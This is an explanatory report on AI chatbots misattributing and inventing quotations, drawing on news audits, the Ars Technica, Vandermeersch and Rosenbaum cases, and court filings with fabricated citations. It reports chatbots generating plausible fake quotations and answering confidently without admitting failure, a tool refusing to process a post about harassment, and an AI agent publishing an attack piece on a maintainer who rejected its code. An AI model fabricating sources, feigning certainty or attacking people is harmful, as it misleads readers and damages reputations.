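This is an inference, because neither audit could observe whether a chatbot had searched, what query it had sent or which pages had come back. The help page also describes the current version of ChatGPT, whose search methods have changed since the tests. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot responses. For weeks, fewer than 0.5% of the ChatGPT searches it recorded had used the "site:" operator, which limits results to one website. On August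 8 the share jumped to 16–17%. Restricting a search this way should help if the model has already identified the right publisher, but it would exclude the original article if the model has guessed wrong.

### OpenAI's objection and the limits of the tests

OpenAI called the 2024 audit "an atypical test of our product" and complained that misattribution was hard to address without "the data and methodology that the Tow Center withheld". The researchers replied that they had described their methodology and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. They released the data with the article, so OpenAI could then examine the individual errors.

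The objection that the test was atypical is stronger. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask for its headline, publisher, date and URL, and the researchers conceded in 2025 that their design might not reflect typical behavior. The 77% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT names the wrong source in an ordinary answer about the news. But people do find unsourced quotations and want to know where they came from, and a chatbot with a search feature seems like a natural place to ask.

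The researchers defended the task by saying that a traditional search engine can do it easily. But they chose only passages for which Google could do it, so the results can't show how much better Google would be than the chatbots on passages in general. They do show that the original articles could be found and that the chatbots mostly failed to find them.

It is harder to blame the test's design for the chatbots' lack of expressed doubt. Although the researchers didn't expect a chatbot to identify every passage, particularly from publishers that had blocked it, they expected it to say when it couldn't, and it could always have given that answer.

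The researchers also warned against applying their findings to all models or news organizations. They could read each publisher's robots.txt file but couldn't see whether it used other blocking tools, such as those from the internet company Cloudflare. They ran each passage through each tool only once and thought a repeat would probably produce different outputs. Much of that randomness averages out in the totals, which cover 200 passages, but not in the results for individual publishers, which cover ten each. ChatGPT's one success in ten for the San Francisco Chronicle is consistent with an underlying success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

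### Newer evidence and the missing rerun

The largest recent test of chatbots on the news, from Stanford University, gives a much better impression of them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, the researchers used a language model to write 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest articles of each of six BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. One question, for example, was about the host city of a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The models gave 12,600 answers to the 2,100 questions, and 88% were correct.

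| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Grok 4's 95% accuracy and Grok 3's 94% error rate come from different tests, so they don't show that the problem has gone away. The Stanford questions asked for a fact and offered five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. More importantly, the chatbots could take the fact from any source, so a model could get every question right and still credit every answer to the wrong publisher.

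The citations show how much the two skills can differ. All the questions came from BBC articles, but Claude never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its responses, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which summarizes the study, attributes the gap at least as much to the BBC's restrictions on crawlers as to differences in search ability. Citing another outlet is fine for a fact such as the location of peace talks, but it is riskier for a quotation, because that outlet may have shortened or translated the words.

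The study's analysis of errors fits the idea that chatbots often rely on a related page instead of the right one. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had relied on a related source that gave different details. Only 3% involved misreading the correct source. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the percentages are rough. In some errors about quotations, a chatbot that lacked the right article used general knowledge of the subject and missed what the speaker had said.

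Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on 100 questions altered to include various false details. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that the BBC had attributed to the Center for Progressive Reform. Grok 4's accuracy on these questions was 70% and GPT-5's was 19%, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A chatbot may therefore confirm a user's mistaken memory of who said something.

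A Canadian study, *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), tested more directly whether chatbots name their sources. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 140 news articles with web search switched on. The responses linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the naming rate rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. These figures count any Canadian source, so they don't measure how often the models named the right one.

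The Tow Center's view in 2026 was pessimistic. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a March essay about false quotations that the former newspaper editor Peter Vandermeersch had published, described the citation problem the center had identified a year earlier as "not only not improving" but spreading through journalism and academic work. The essay gives examples of false quotations in print but no new measurements of chatbots, and CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), from February, only restates the earlier findings. CJR's list of articles by Aisvarya Chandrasekar, who co-wrote the 2025 audit, runs to the end of October 2026 and includes no rerun of the excerpt test.

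No rerun of the tests therefore supports the claim that chatbots have not improved at this task. The essay may still be right that false quotations are spreading. If many more people use chatbots to write, the number of errors in print can rise even while the error rate per answer falls. The Stanford results don't measure improvement in naming sources, but they make some improvement plausible, since current models are evidently good at finding news. A rerun would be fairly simple but would need new articles, because newer models may have seen the old ones in training.

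## Three publishing cases of 2026: a blocked page, a summary and an edited manuscript

The audits examined finished answers, so the researchers could only guess how a quotation had gone wrong. In 2026, three professional writers who had published false quotations described how they had used AI, and their accounts explain some of what happened between the chatbot's answer and publication. Benj Edwards reported on AI for the technology site Ars Technica, Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, and Steven Rosenbaum had just published a book about AI and truth. All three were explaining their own mistakes, so it helps to compare their accounts with what other people found.

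### Ars Technica: a refusal and a paraphrase

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python plotting library, rejected a code change because it seemed to come from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision. An article attacking him soon appeared on the agent's website. Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and on February 13, Ars Technica published a story that quoted the blog.

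Shambaugh had not written the quoted words. One false quotation began, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale." Another, reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, included the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that it had generated plausible ones when it couldn't open his blog page. His blog's settings block AI programs, and he had tried to change them the day before without success.

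Edwards gave a different explanation in a February 15 statement, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints. He had a draft from Thursday and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new post. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to "extract relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool would not process the post, and Edwards attributed this to content rules because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes and then into the article. He was in bed with Covid and a fever, and he didn't check the quotations against the blog.

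If this is right, ChatGPT had the post because Edwards had pasted it in, so the blog's settings made no difference and the false words didn't come from a failed attempt to open the page. Shambaugh made his guess before Edwards explained himself, and nothing in the statement supports it.

The statement doesn't include what ChatGPT wrote, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT presented the sentences as quotations. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) implies that it did by referring to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", but Edwards's word "paraphrased" suggests that it didn't. A chatbot explaining why another tool might have refused a post would naturally describe what the post was about. If Edwards copied part of that description into notes that he meant to fill with exact extracts, he turned a paraphrase into a false quotation, even though ChatGPT hadn't misquoted anyone.

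The published sentences read like descriptions. They contain nothing about the plotting library or what happened to Shambaugh, and they are blander than his own prose. In his follow-up post, he complained of "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". That is close in meaning to the false sentence about human intent, but he sounds annoyed.

In the notes, a paraphrase looked the same as an extract. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had trusted him to provide accurate quotations. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* asked whether anyone at the site checks quotations against their sources before publication. Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long, so checking the quotations against it would have taken a few minutes.

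Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, said a review of recent work had found no other problems. The site later dismissed Edwards, according to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026). It also responded by publishing its AI policy for readers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*.

### How a failed fetch can end in invented quotations

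Shambaugh's guess doesn't fit Edwards's account, but it describes a real weakness of chatbots that read web pages. In a similar case, the Tow Center asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to summarize a New York Times article and got a summary of other outlets' coverage.

Suppose a user pastes a link into a chatbot and asks for the three best quotations from the article. The chatbot's software requests the page, but the website returns an error message or a subscription notice. The model's context now contains the user's request, the web address and perhaps a line about the error, but none of the article. The address often includes most of the headline, so the model still has a subject and possibly the author's name.

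The model then generates its answer from that material. Two likely openings are "I couldn't open this page" and a list of three quotations. The list is likely because the user asked for one and the headline suggests what the quotations might be about. After an opening quotation mark, the most likely next words are ones the author might have written. The finished list looks exactly like a list of real extracts, because its format comes from the user's request and doesn't depend on whether the page loaded.

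A partly loaded page may be worse. Many news sites show non-subscribers only the first two paragraphs. A model that receives only those paragraphs could copy one real quotation and fabricate two more to complete the list. A user who checks the first quotation and finds it on the page will probably trust the others.

Asking the chatbot whether it read the article doesn't help much, because the reply is also generated text. Some chatbots show which pages they opened, which is better evidence, but they may not show how much of each page the model received. A reader can find out whether the article contains the quotation by opening the page and searching for the words.

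### Vandermeersch: quotations taken from summaries

Vandermeersch ran the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis from 2022 to 2025 and then became its fellow in journalism and society, as Euronews (2026) reports. In that role he wrote a newsletter about the press and democracy. One of his first posts warned that text generated by language models put "the future of truth itself" at stake, according to a column by Fintan O'Toole in The Irish Times (2026).

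In early March 2026, Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos contacted CJR about a post Vandermeersch had written on its special issue about the future of journalism. The post quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. CJR says that none of them appeared in the issue, and van den Bos couldn't find their quotations anywhere else.

NRC, Vandermeersch's old newspaper, found fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Euronews adds that NRC counted "dozens" of false quotations and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Mediahuis, which also owns NRC, suspended him.

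Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarize reports and had then written from the summaries, assuming they were accurate. He said that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" and should have presented the words as paraphrases. The Journal names ChatGPT and Perplexity among the tools he used. OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes*, an entry in an incident monitor written with the help of AI, adds "Google Notebook", presumably NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads.

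It is easy to see how this could happen. Imagine a report on local newspapers in which an editor, Ana Ruiz, says that readers "sometimes forgive a mistake if we own up quickly". Later in the same chapter, a survey links corrections to trust. A chatbot summarizes the chapter as "Ruiz argues that prompt corrections build trust." A writer in a hurry turns this into a livelier sentence:

"Prompt corrections build trust," says Ruiz.

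The writer has copied the summary faithfully, but Ruiz never said those words. The report used quotation marks to separate her words from the rest of the chapter. The summary dropped them, replaced her "sometimes" with a general claim and credited her with the survey's result. None of this is a serious fault in a summary, since readers expect a summary to condense. But a writer would need the report to put the quotation marks back in the right places.

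A summary can also contain quotation marks. The words inside them look more trustworthy than the rest of the summary but may be no closer to the original.

Like Vandermeersch, a journalist writing in The New York Times confused a summary with a quotation. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps for the trade publication Press Gazette, describes how the newspaper attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he had not used.

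### The objection that there was nothing to paraphrase

The writer of the CJR essay, one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, rejected his explanation, arguing that the words "could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist". The writer had spent some time looking for any occasion when they might have talked about "immersive knowledge", a phrase in the false quotation, and had found none.

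The objection seems right for the post about CJR's issue. If the eight people weren't in the issue, an accurate summary couldn't have reported their views, so the inventions were either already in the summary or came from somewhere else. A model that had little of the issue in its context might well have filled a summary with people who often comment on journalism, and with opinions that suited them. It would then have been rebuilding from gist both who spoke and what they said.

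Vandermeersch's statement allows for this, because he also said he had fallen into "the trap of hallucinations". More surprisingly, he said some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of people's words. If so, a person wrote some of the false quotations, perhaps after reading an AI summary. CJR therefore says that 15 posts contained quotations that were "AI-generated, or otherwise fabricated". Without his chats and drafts, nobody else can tell how many of the quotations were AI-generated and how many were fabricated in another way.

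This distinction affects how the error can be corrected. Removing the quotation marks would have fixed the sentence about Ruiz reasonably well, since she does think that owning up to mistakes helps, but it would not have fixed an invented remark. "She believes that journalism needs immersive knowledge" is still a false statement about a real person if she has never expressed that belief, and readers would find it even harder to check without exact words to search for.

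### Rosenbaum: 26 quotations in an edited book

Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* came out on May 12, 2026, with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. On May 17, the New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation that the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. On May 19, the Times reported that the sections it had reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations.

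The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes five of them in enough detail to identify the kind of error:

| Person quoted | What the book printed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing a language model to a mirror, which she says she never said | Fabricated |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, which she says contains neither | Fabricated (both) |
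| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | Her real words from a 2023 radio interview, credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | Misattributed |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A real phrase of his, followed by words he says he did not use | Partly real, partly fabricated |

McIntyre said that the ideas in the quotations attributed to him were "concordant with my work" and would have been acceptable without quotation marks. Barrett said that the quotations attributed to her were wrong as well as fake. One was "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", and she objected that emotions aren't reactions at all and that she tends to avoid the concept of truth. A model could easily have produced that sentence from the general subject of her work. It sounds like popular psychology, and her actual position is unusual enough that the most likely wording misstates it.

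Rosenbaum first acknowledged "a handful" of bad quotations. By October the number had grown to 26, according to his Fortune essay, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). The notes to a November podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), give "about 20" AI-fabricated quotations. The two numbers may be compatible if the 26 include real quotations with the wrong source, such as Broussard's, but neither account explains the difference. Both totals come from Rosenbaum's side. The five quotations the Times checked are the best evidence of what went wrong, because the reporters asked the people quoted. But they are less than a fifth of the 26 and weren't chosen at random, so they can't show which kind of error was most common.

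### Did editing change the quotations?

Rosenbaum says that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. The acknowledgments disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and Claude. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In Rosenbaum's account, the AI "fixed" some quotations during this process, apparently to improve them. Errors such as dead links and quotations with no source were easy to catch, but some that read smoothly survived.

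The mechanism is plausible because a chatbot asked to polish a paragraph generates a new one, including a new version of any quotation in it, rather than correcting the existing text in place. The model can copy the quotation unchanged, but the instruction to improve the prose favors smoother wording. Perplexity's change from "funny" to "loving" in the Payne family's statement is the kind of edit that would pass unnoticed in a polished draft.

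Repeated polishing would make this worse. If each pass had a 1% chance of changing a given quotation, five passes would change about 5% of them, or roughly ten in a book with 200 quotations. These numbers are invented, and Rosenbaum's five rounds involved human editors, but the example illustrates why more editing doesn't necessarily make quotations safer when a language model does part of it. Pixel Envy wrote about Ars Technica that a ban on AI tools will be hard to maintain as language models become part of ordinary spelling and grammar checkers.

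Still, editing can't easily explain all five quotations the Times described. It fits McIntyre's best, because a real phrase runs into words that a model could have added to complete the thought. It doesn't fit Broussard's, which was a real remark attributed to the wrong source. More plausibly, a chatbot answered a research question with the remark and named her best-known book as the source. Swisher's and Barrett's quotations could be heavily rewritten versions of something real, but no one has identified any originals, and it seems more likely that a model generated the quotations during research or drafting.

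Comparing the drafts for all 26 quotations could settle much of this, and would be more useful than any general account of how AI behaves. If a quotation was correct in an early draft and wrong in a later one, it was changed during editing, and the tracked changes might show when. Editing was not the cause if the quotation was wrong when it first appeared.

Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors and paid for a page-by-page check and a revised edition. He also argued that the errors don't diminish the questions the book raises. He is partly right, since a false quotation from Swisher doesn't disprove that AI can mislead people. But a reader who accepted a claim because Barrett, an expert on emotion, seemed to support it no longer has that reason to believe it.

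Rosenbaum's October essay contains a smaller example of the same problem. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may match ChatGPT's reply exactly, but it isn't a statement by OpenAI and is poor evidence of the company's position.

### What exposed the errors and what would have prevented them

In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. Shambaugh and Ars Technica's readers noticed within hours, because Shambaugh knew what he had written and the article named his blog. Vandermeersch's newsletter had run for about five months before van den Bos investigated it. Rosenbaum's book had been out for less than a week when Mullin asked about a quotation with no named speaker.

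These cases came to light partly because of who was involved. Most of the people quoted were alive, well known and easy to reach, and reporters are drawn to stories about a former editor or an author writing about truth. A false quotation from an obscure report or a dead author is much less likely to attract attention. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often false quotations get into print.

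Opening each cited source before publication and searching it for the quoted words would probably have caught every false quotation that the reports describe. Harbinger lists this check among the lessons of Rosenbaum's experience, and advises clicking every link and confirming that the exact words are on the page. Judges and opposing lawyers often expose false quotations in legal filings the same way, by opening the cited case.

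Someone who searched the whole web for Broussard's words might have found the radio interview and accepted the quotation, but a search of *Artificial Unintelligence* would have shown that the citation was wrong. Someone who searched for only the first few words of McIntyre's quotation would have found them and missed the fabricated ending. The DARPA researcher was not named, so there was no one to contact, and the book needed a document or a record of an interview to support the quotation.

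Contacting the speaker is a useful backup but a weaker test, because people who talk for a living can't remember every sentence, and some would presumably accept a false quotation that sounded like them. Swisher could answer at once, but McIntyre said only that he had never "to my knowledge" used the phrase. The CJR writer spent many minutes looking for the remark and still added "as far as I can tell" to the denial.

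The time needed to check the quotations varied a great deal. Edwards had a few quotations from one short post. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, and at ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 67 hours. That is a lot of tedious work, but little compared with the 15 months of editing he describes. Harbinger says some 30 people worked on the book without catching the errors. The number of readers makes little difference if each checks the prose and assumes somebody else has checked the quotations.

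CJR mentions a new book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin that appeared to contain quotations that didn't exist and some citations with "ChatGPT" left in the web address. Such an address suggests that the writer reached the page through the chatbot. That is a reason to check the quotation, but it doesn't show whether the quotation is accurate.

### False quotations that become sources

A false quotation in print can mislead the next person who looks for a quotation. Suppose a chatbot retrieves the Ars Technica story, copies Shambaugh's supposed words exactly and links to the story. A user who opens the link will find the words on a respected publication's site, and will discover the problem only by checking Shambaugh's blog.

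Shambaugh worried about this as soon as he saw the article. An AI agent had already attacked him online, and a major outlet had now added false statements to what he called "the persistent public record". He did not report a chatbot repeating the false quotations, and neither did CJR or the Times in their accounts of the other two cases. When the CJR writer searched for the remark about immersive knowledge, Google's AI Overview wrongly pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the writer on a different subject, but it didn't repeat Vandermeersch's invention.

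Some of Vandermeersch's posts also ran as articles in Mediahuis newspapers, and the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph have since taken them down, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026). Until then, a search could have returned the same post from both a newsletter and a newspaper, which might have looked like independent confirmation.

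The removed Ars Technica story is still available in an archived version, which Shambaugh's follow-up post links to. The post also reproduces one of the false quotations in full, with a note that Ars Technica had misquoted him. Those words, which were not on his blog on February 13, now appear there. A person who reads the note will understand that the quotation is false, but a program that only checks whether the words appear on Shambaugh's site would accept it as genuine.

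Aftermath pointed out that news sites usually correct an inaccurate story and leave it online. Someone who follows an old link to a corrected story finds the explanation, but the link to the Ars Technica story led to an error page. Printed books are harder to fix. Rosenbaum's revised edition quotes Swisher correctly, but the first edition still contains the remark about the mirror, which she never made, and anyone who quotes it from there can cite an accurate page number.

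## False quotations from real cases in court filings

Court filings are a good place to study false quotations. Lawyers quote earlier rulings because a judge may have to follow them, and a single word can decide the argument. If an opinion says that a court "may" award costs, a brief that quotes it as "must" misstates the rule. The opinions are public, a legal citation usually gives the page of the quoted words, and the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check them. Scientific American notes that such errors are comparatively easy to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims. In the Delaware case described below, the opposing lawyers reported false quotations within five days, whereas Vandermeersch's newsletter ran for months before anyone investigated it.

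The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), involved decisions that did not exist. Lawyers suing an airline over a personal injury used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, their filing cited at least six invented decisions, with invented quotations. When the court asked questions, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

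Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* calls a wholly invented case the easiest kind of false citation to catch with verification tools. A search for its name finds nothing. A false quotation from a real case passes that test because the name, court and year are correct and the link opens a genuine opinion, so someone has to search the opinion for the quoted words. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court, observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Charlotin's entry for *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, a 2025 Israeli case, describes a filing that appeared to quote one of the judge's own judgments, in words the judgment did not contain.

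### What the database counts

Charlotin started collecting these decisions in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations, the usual term for material that AI invents, were a problem in court. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

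Charlotin includes a case if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin does include some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. The court often doesn't know which program was responsible. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 466 listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Some of the false quotations may therefore be ordinary human mistakes.

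Pfefferkorn explains that the database separates fabricated cases from false quotations and misrepresentations of real ones. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 14 (28%) listed false quotations, 42 listed fabricated material, and 28 listed misrepresented law. Many listed more than one kind of error. These 50 decisions cover only eleven days, so the share with false quotations could be quite different in the whole database. The 28% may also understate how often false quotations occur, since a judge who has already found an invented case has little reason to check every quotation from the real ones.

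Five of the 14 entries listed no fabricated material, so a check for nonexistent cases would have found nothing wrong. The consequences varied. In *Curtin v. Watts*, a person without a lawyer received a warning for two false quotations. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a lawyer had used ChatGPT, and a federal court in Alabama disqualified the lawyer from the case, and from the court for six months. The only errors listed were four false quotations.

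None of this gives an error rate. To calculate one, Charlotin would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI and how many quotations those filings contained, including the accurate ones. He would also need to know how many false quotations nobody noticed and how many a judge noticed but ignored. The database also counts cases, not quotations, so a brief with one false quotation adds as much to the total as a brief with nine. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered", which may be right, but the database can't confirm it.

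The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert's article appeared. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline will probably disappear as he finds more decisions. Vaquill reported a total of 2,184 on October 10, so the database grew by 150 in about six weeks, and at least 33 of the added decisions must date from before October. More importantly for quotations, these totals combine every kind of error. If models stopped inventing cases but misquoted real ones as often as before, the total would still fall.

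### *Leiske v. Kidd*: the quotation marks come off

A Delaware dispute shows how a false quotation can persist after it has been corrected. The plaintiffs wanted the defendants to pay their legal costs during the litigation, which Delaware lawyers call advancement. A magistrate ruled on the question, and the defendants objected. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes what followed in a July 1 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*

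The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on January 22. On January 27, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations before filing. They also submitted a corrected brief, in which they removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law but kept the statements.

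Will gives the example of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in someone else's interest) "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". According to Will, *Perconti* concerns "the use of corporate funds for one's personal benefit" and does not contain that principle. Her order implies that the original brief had put the sentence in quotation marks.

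If so, the court in *Perconti* neither wrote the quoted words nor expressed the idea. The error is still easy to understand, because the case and the sentence both involve personal interests and company money, and the sentence sounds like something a Delaware judge might write. The quotation was probably also useful to people who had to show that their own interests didn't disqualify them from having their costs paid. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that the legal material AI invents often favors the user.

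In a letter on January 29, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, defended the corrected brief. He wrote that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", and accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage". He also said they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a court. She ordered Rollo to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements, and whether he had personally read the opinions when he made the correction.

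Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, apologized and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that in November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and spared the firm. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which he had used to help draft and condense the arguments. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Rollo left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

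It's unclear how the quotation marks got there. A model asked to condense an argument could have put them around a lawyer's own description of a case, or it could have generated the whole sentence. Will asked Rollo for a timeline of how he had used the tool, which might clarify this.

Another court had already rejected this kind of correction. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found in December 2025 that lawyers had deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that depended on them. According to Vaquill's summary, the court called this a coverup.

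### False words and false law

Removing quotation marks can be the right correction. It depends on whether the opinion supports the statement, which is a separate matter from whether it contains the words. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line quoted by Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Will wrote in *Leiske* that using AI to prepare filings is "not inherently problematic", provided that the lawyer carefully verifies the output. A brief could use these two opinions well or badly in several ways. The second and third quotations below are invented for illustration:

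| What a brief might say | Are the quoted words in the opinion? | Does the opinion support the point? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* holds that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" | Yes | Yes |
| *Mata* holds that "an invented decision has no legal force" | No | Yes |
| *Mata* holds that "counsel need not confirm that a decision exists" | No | No |
| *Leiske* calls AI use "not inherently problematic", so lawyers need not check its output | Yes | No |

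Deleting the quotation marks would fix the false quotation about legal force, because *Mata* does support that point. Deleting them from the quotation about confirming that a decision exists would leave a claim that is just as false and harder to check, as happened with the brief in *Leiske*. The last row shows that an exact quotation can still mislead if the writer leaves out the condition that follows it.

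A statement can be correct law even if the cited case doesn't support it, because another case might. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the underlying dispute in February, when Will upheld the magistrate's report. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A win therefore doesn't show that the quotations in a filing were accurate.

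Judges treat these errors separately. Folsom's *Bogus AI Generated Case Citations* quotes a federal judge in Maine who found that one lawyer had cited several cases for propositions they didn't support, included quoted language that the judge could not locate in the sources, and given the wrong page for other quotations. Wrong page numbers make quotations slower to check, but they are the mildest of these faults because the quoted words may still be accurate.

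Fabricated quotations are also easier to count than misstatements of law. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces a decision in which a court borrowed its scale of penalties from an earlier case. A false citation cost $500, while a false quotation or a misstatement of the law cost $1,000. The brief had 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, which came to $16,500. Having capped the penalty at $10,000, the court did not count the incorrect statements of law. A text search can show that a quotation is missing from an opinion, but someone has to read the opinion, and perhaps argue about it, to decide whether it supports a proposition. Misstated holdings are also harder to trace to a model because, as the NYSBA article points out, lawyers were stretching the meaning of cases long before AI.

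### Legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering still make mistakes, although retrieval should make invented decisions less common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for leading products. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026) admitted to using Westlaw's AI tool CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court warned that even products from trusted legal technology companies carry a risk of errors.

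The range of 17% to 33% covers hallucinations in general, not just false quotations. A tool could describe a holding correctly but attribute invented words to the judge, or quote the judge exactly but draw the wrong conclusion. A single score for the whole answer can't distinguish these errors. A lawyer who plans to copy a quotation into a brief needs a test that records separately whether the words are in the cited opinion and whether the opinion supports the point.

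## Books, poems and scripture: how much text models can repeat from memory

A chatbot that answers without retrieving a document can quote only from memory. This works well for a few texts. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, can reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 2% of most other books researchers have tested it on.

Much of this research grew out of copyright lawsuits. Authors who sue AI companies often say that language models store copies of books, and the companies reply that a model holds only statistical patterns. Researchers testing those claims have also produced some of the best evidence of when a model can quote correctly.

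### Continuing a passage from a book

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others have used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

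Researchers took a 100-token passage from a book, gave a model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

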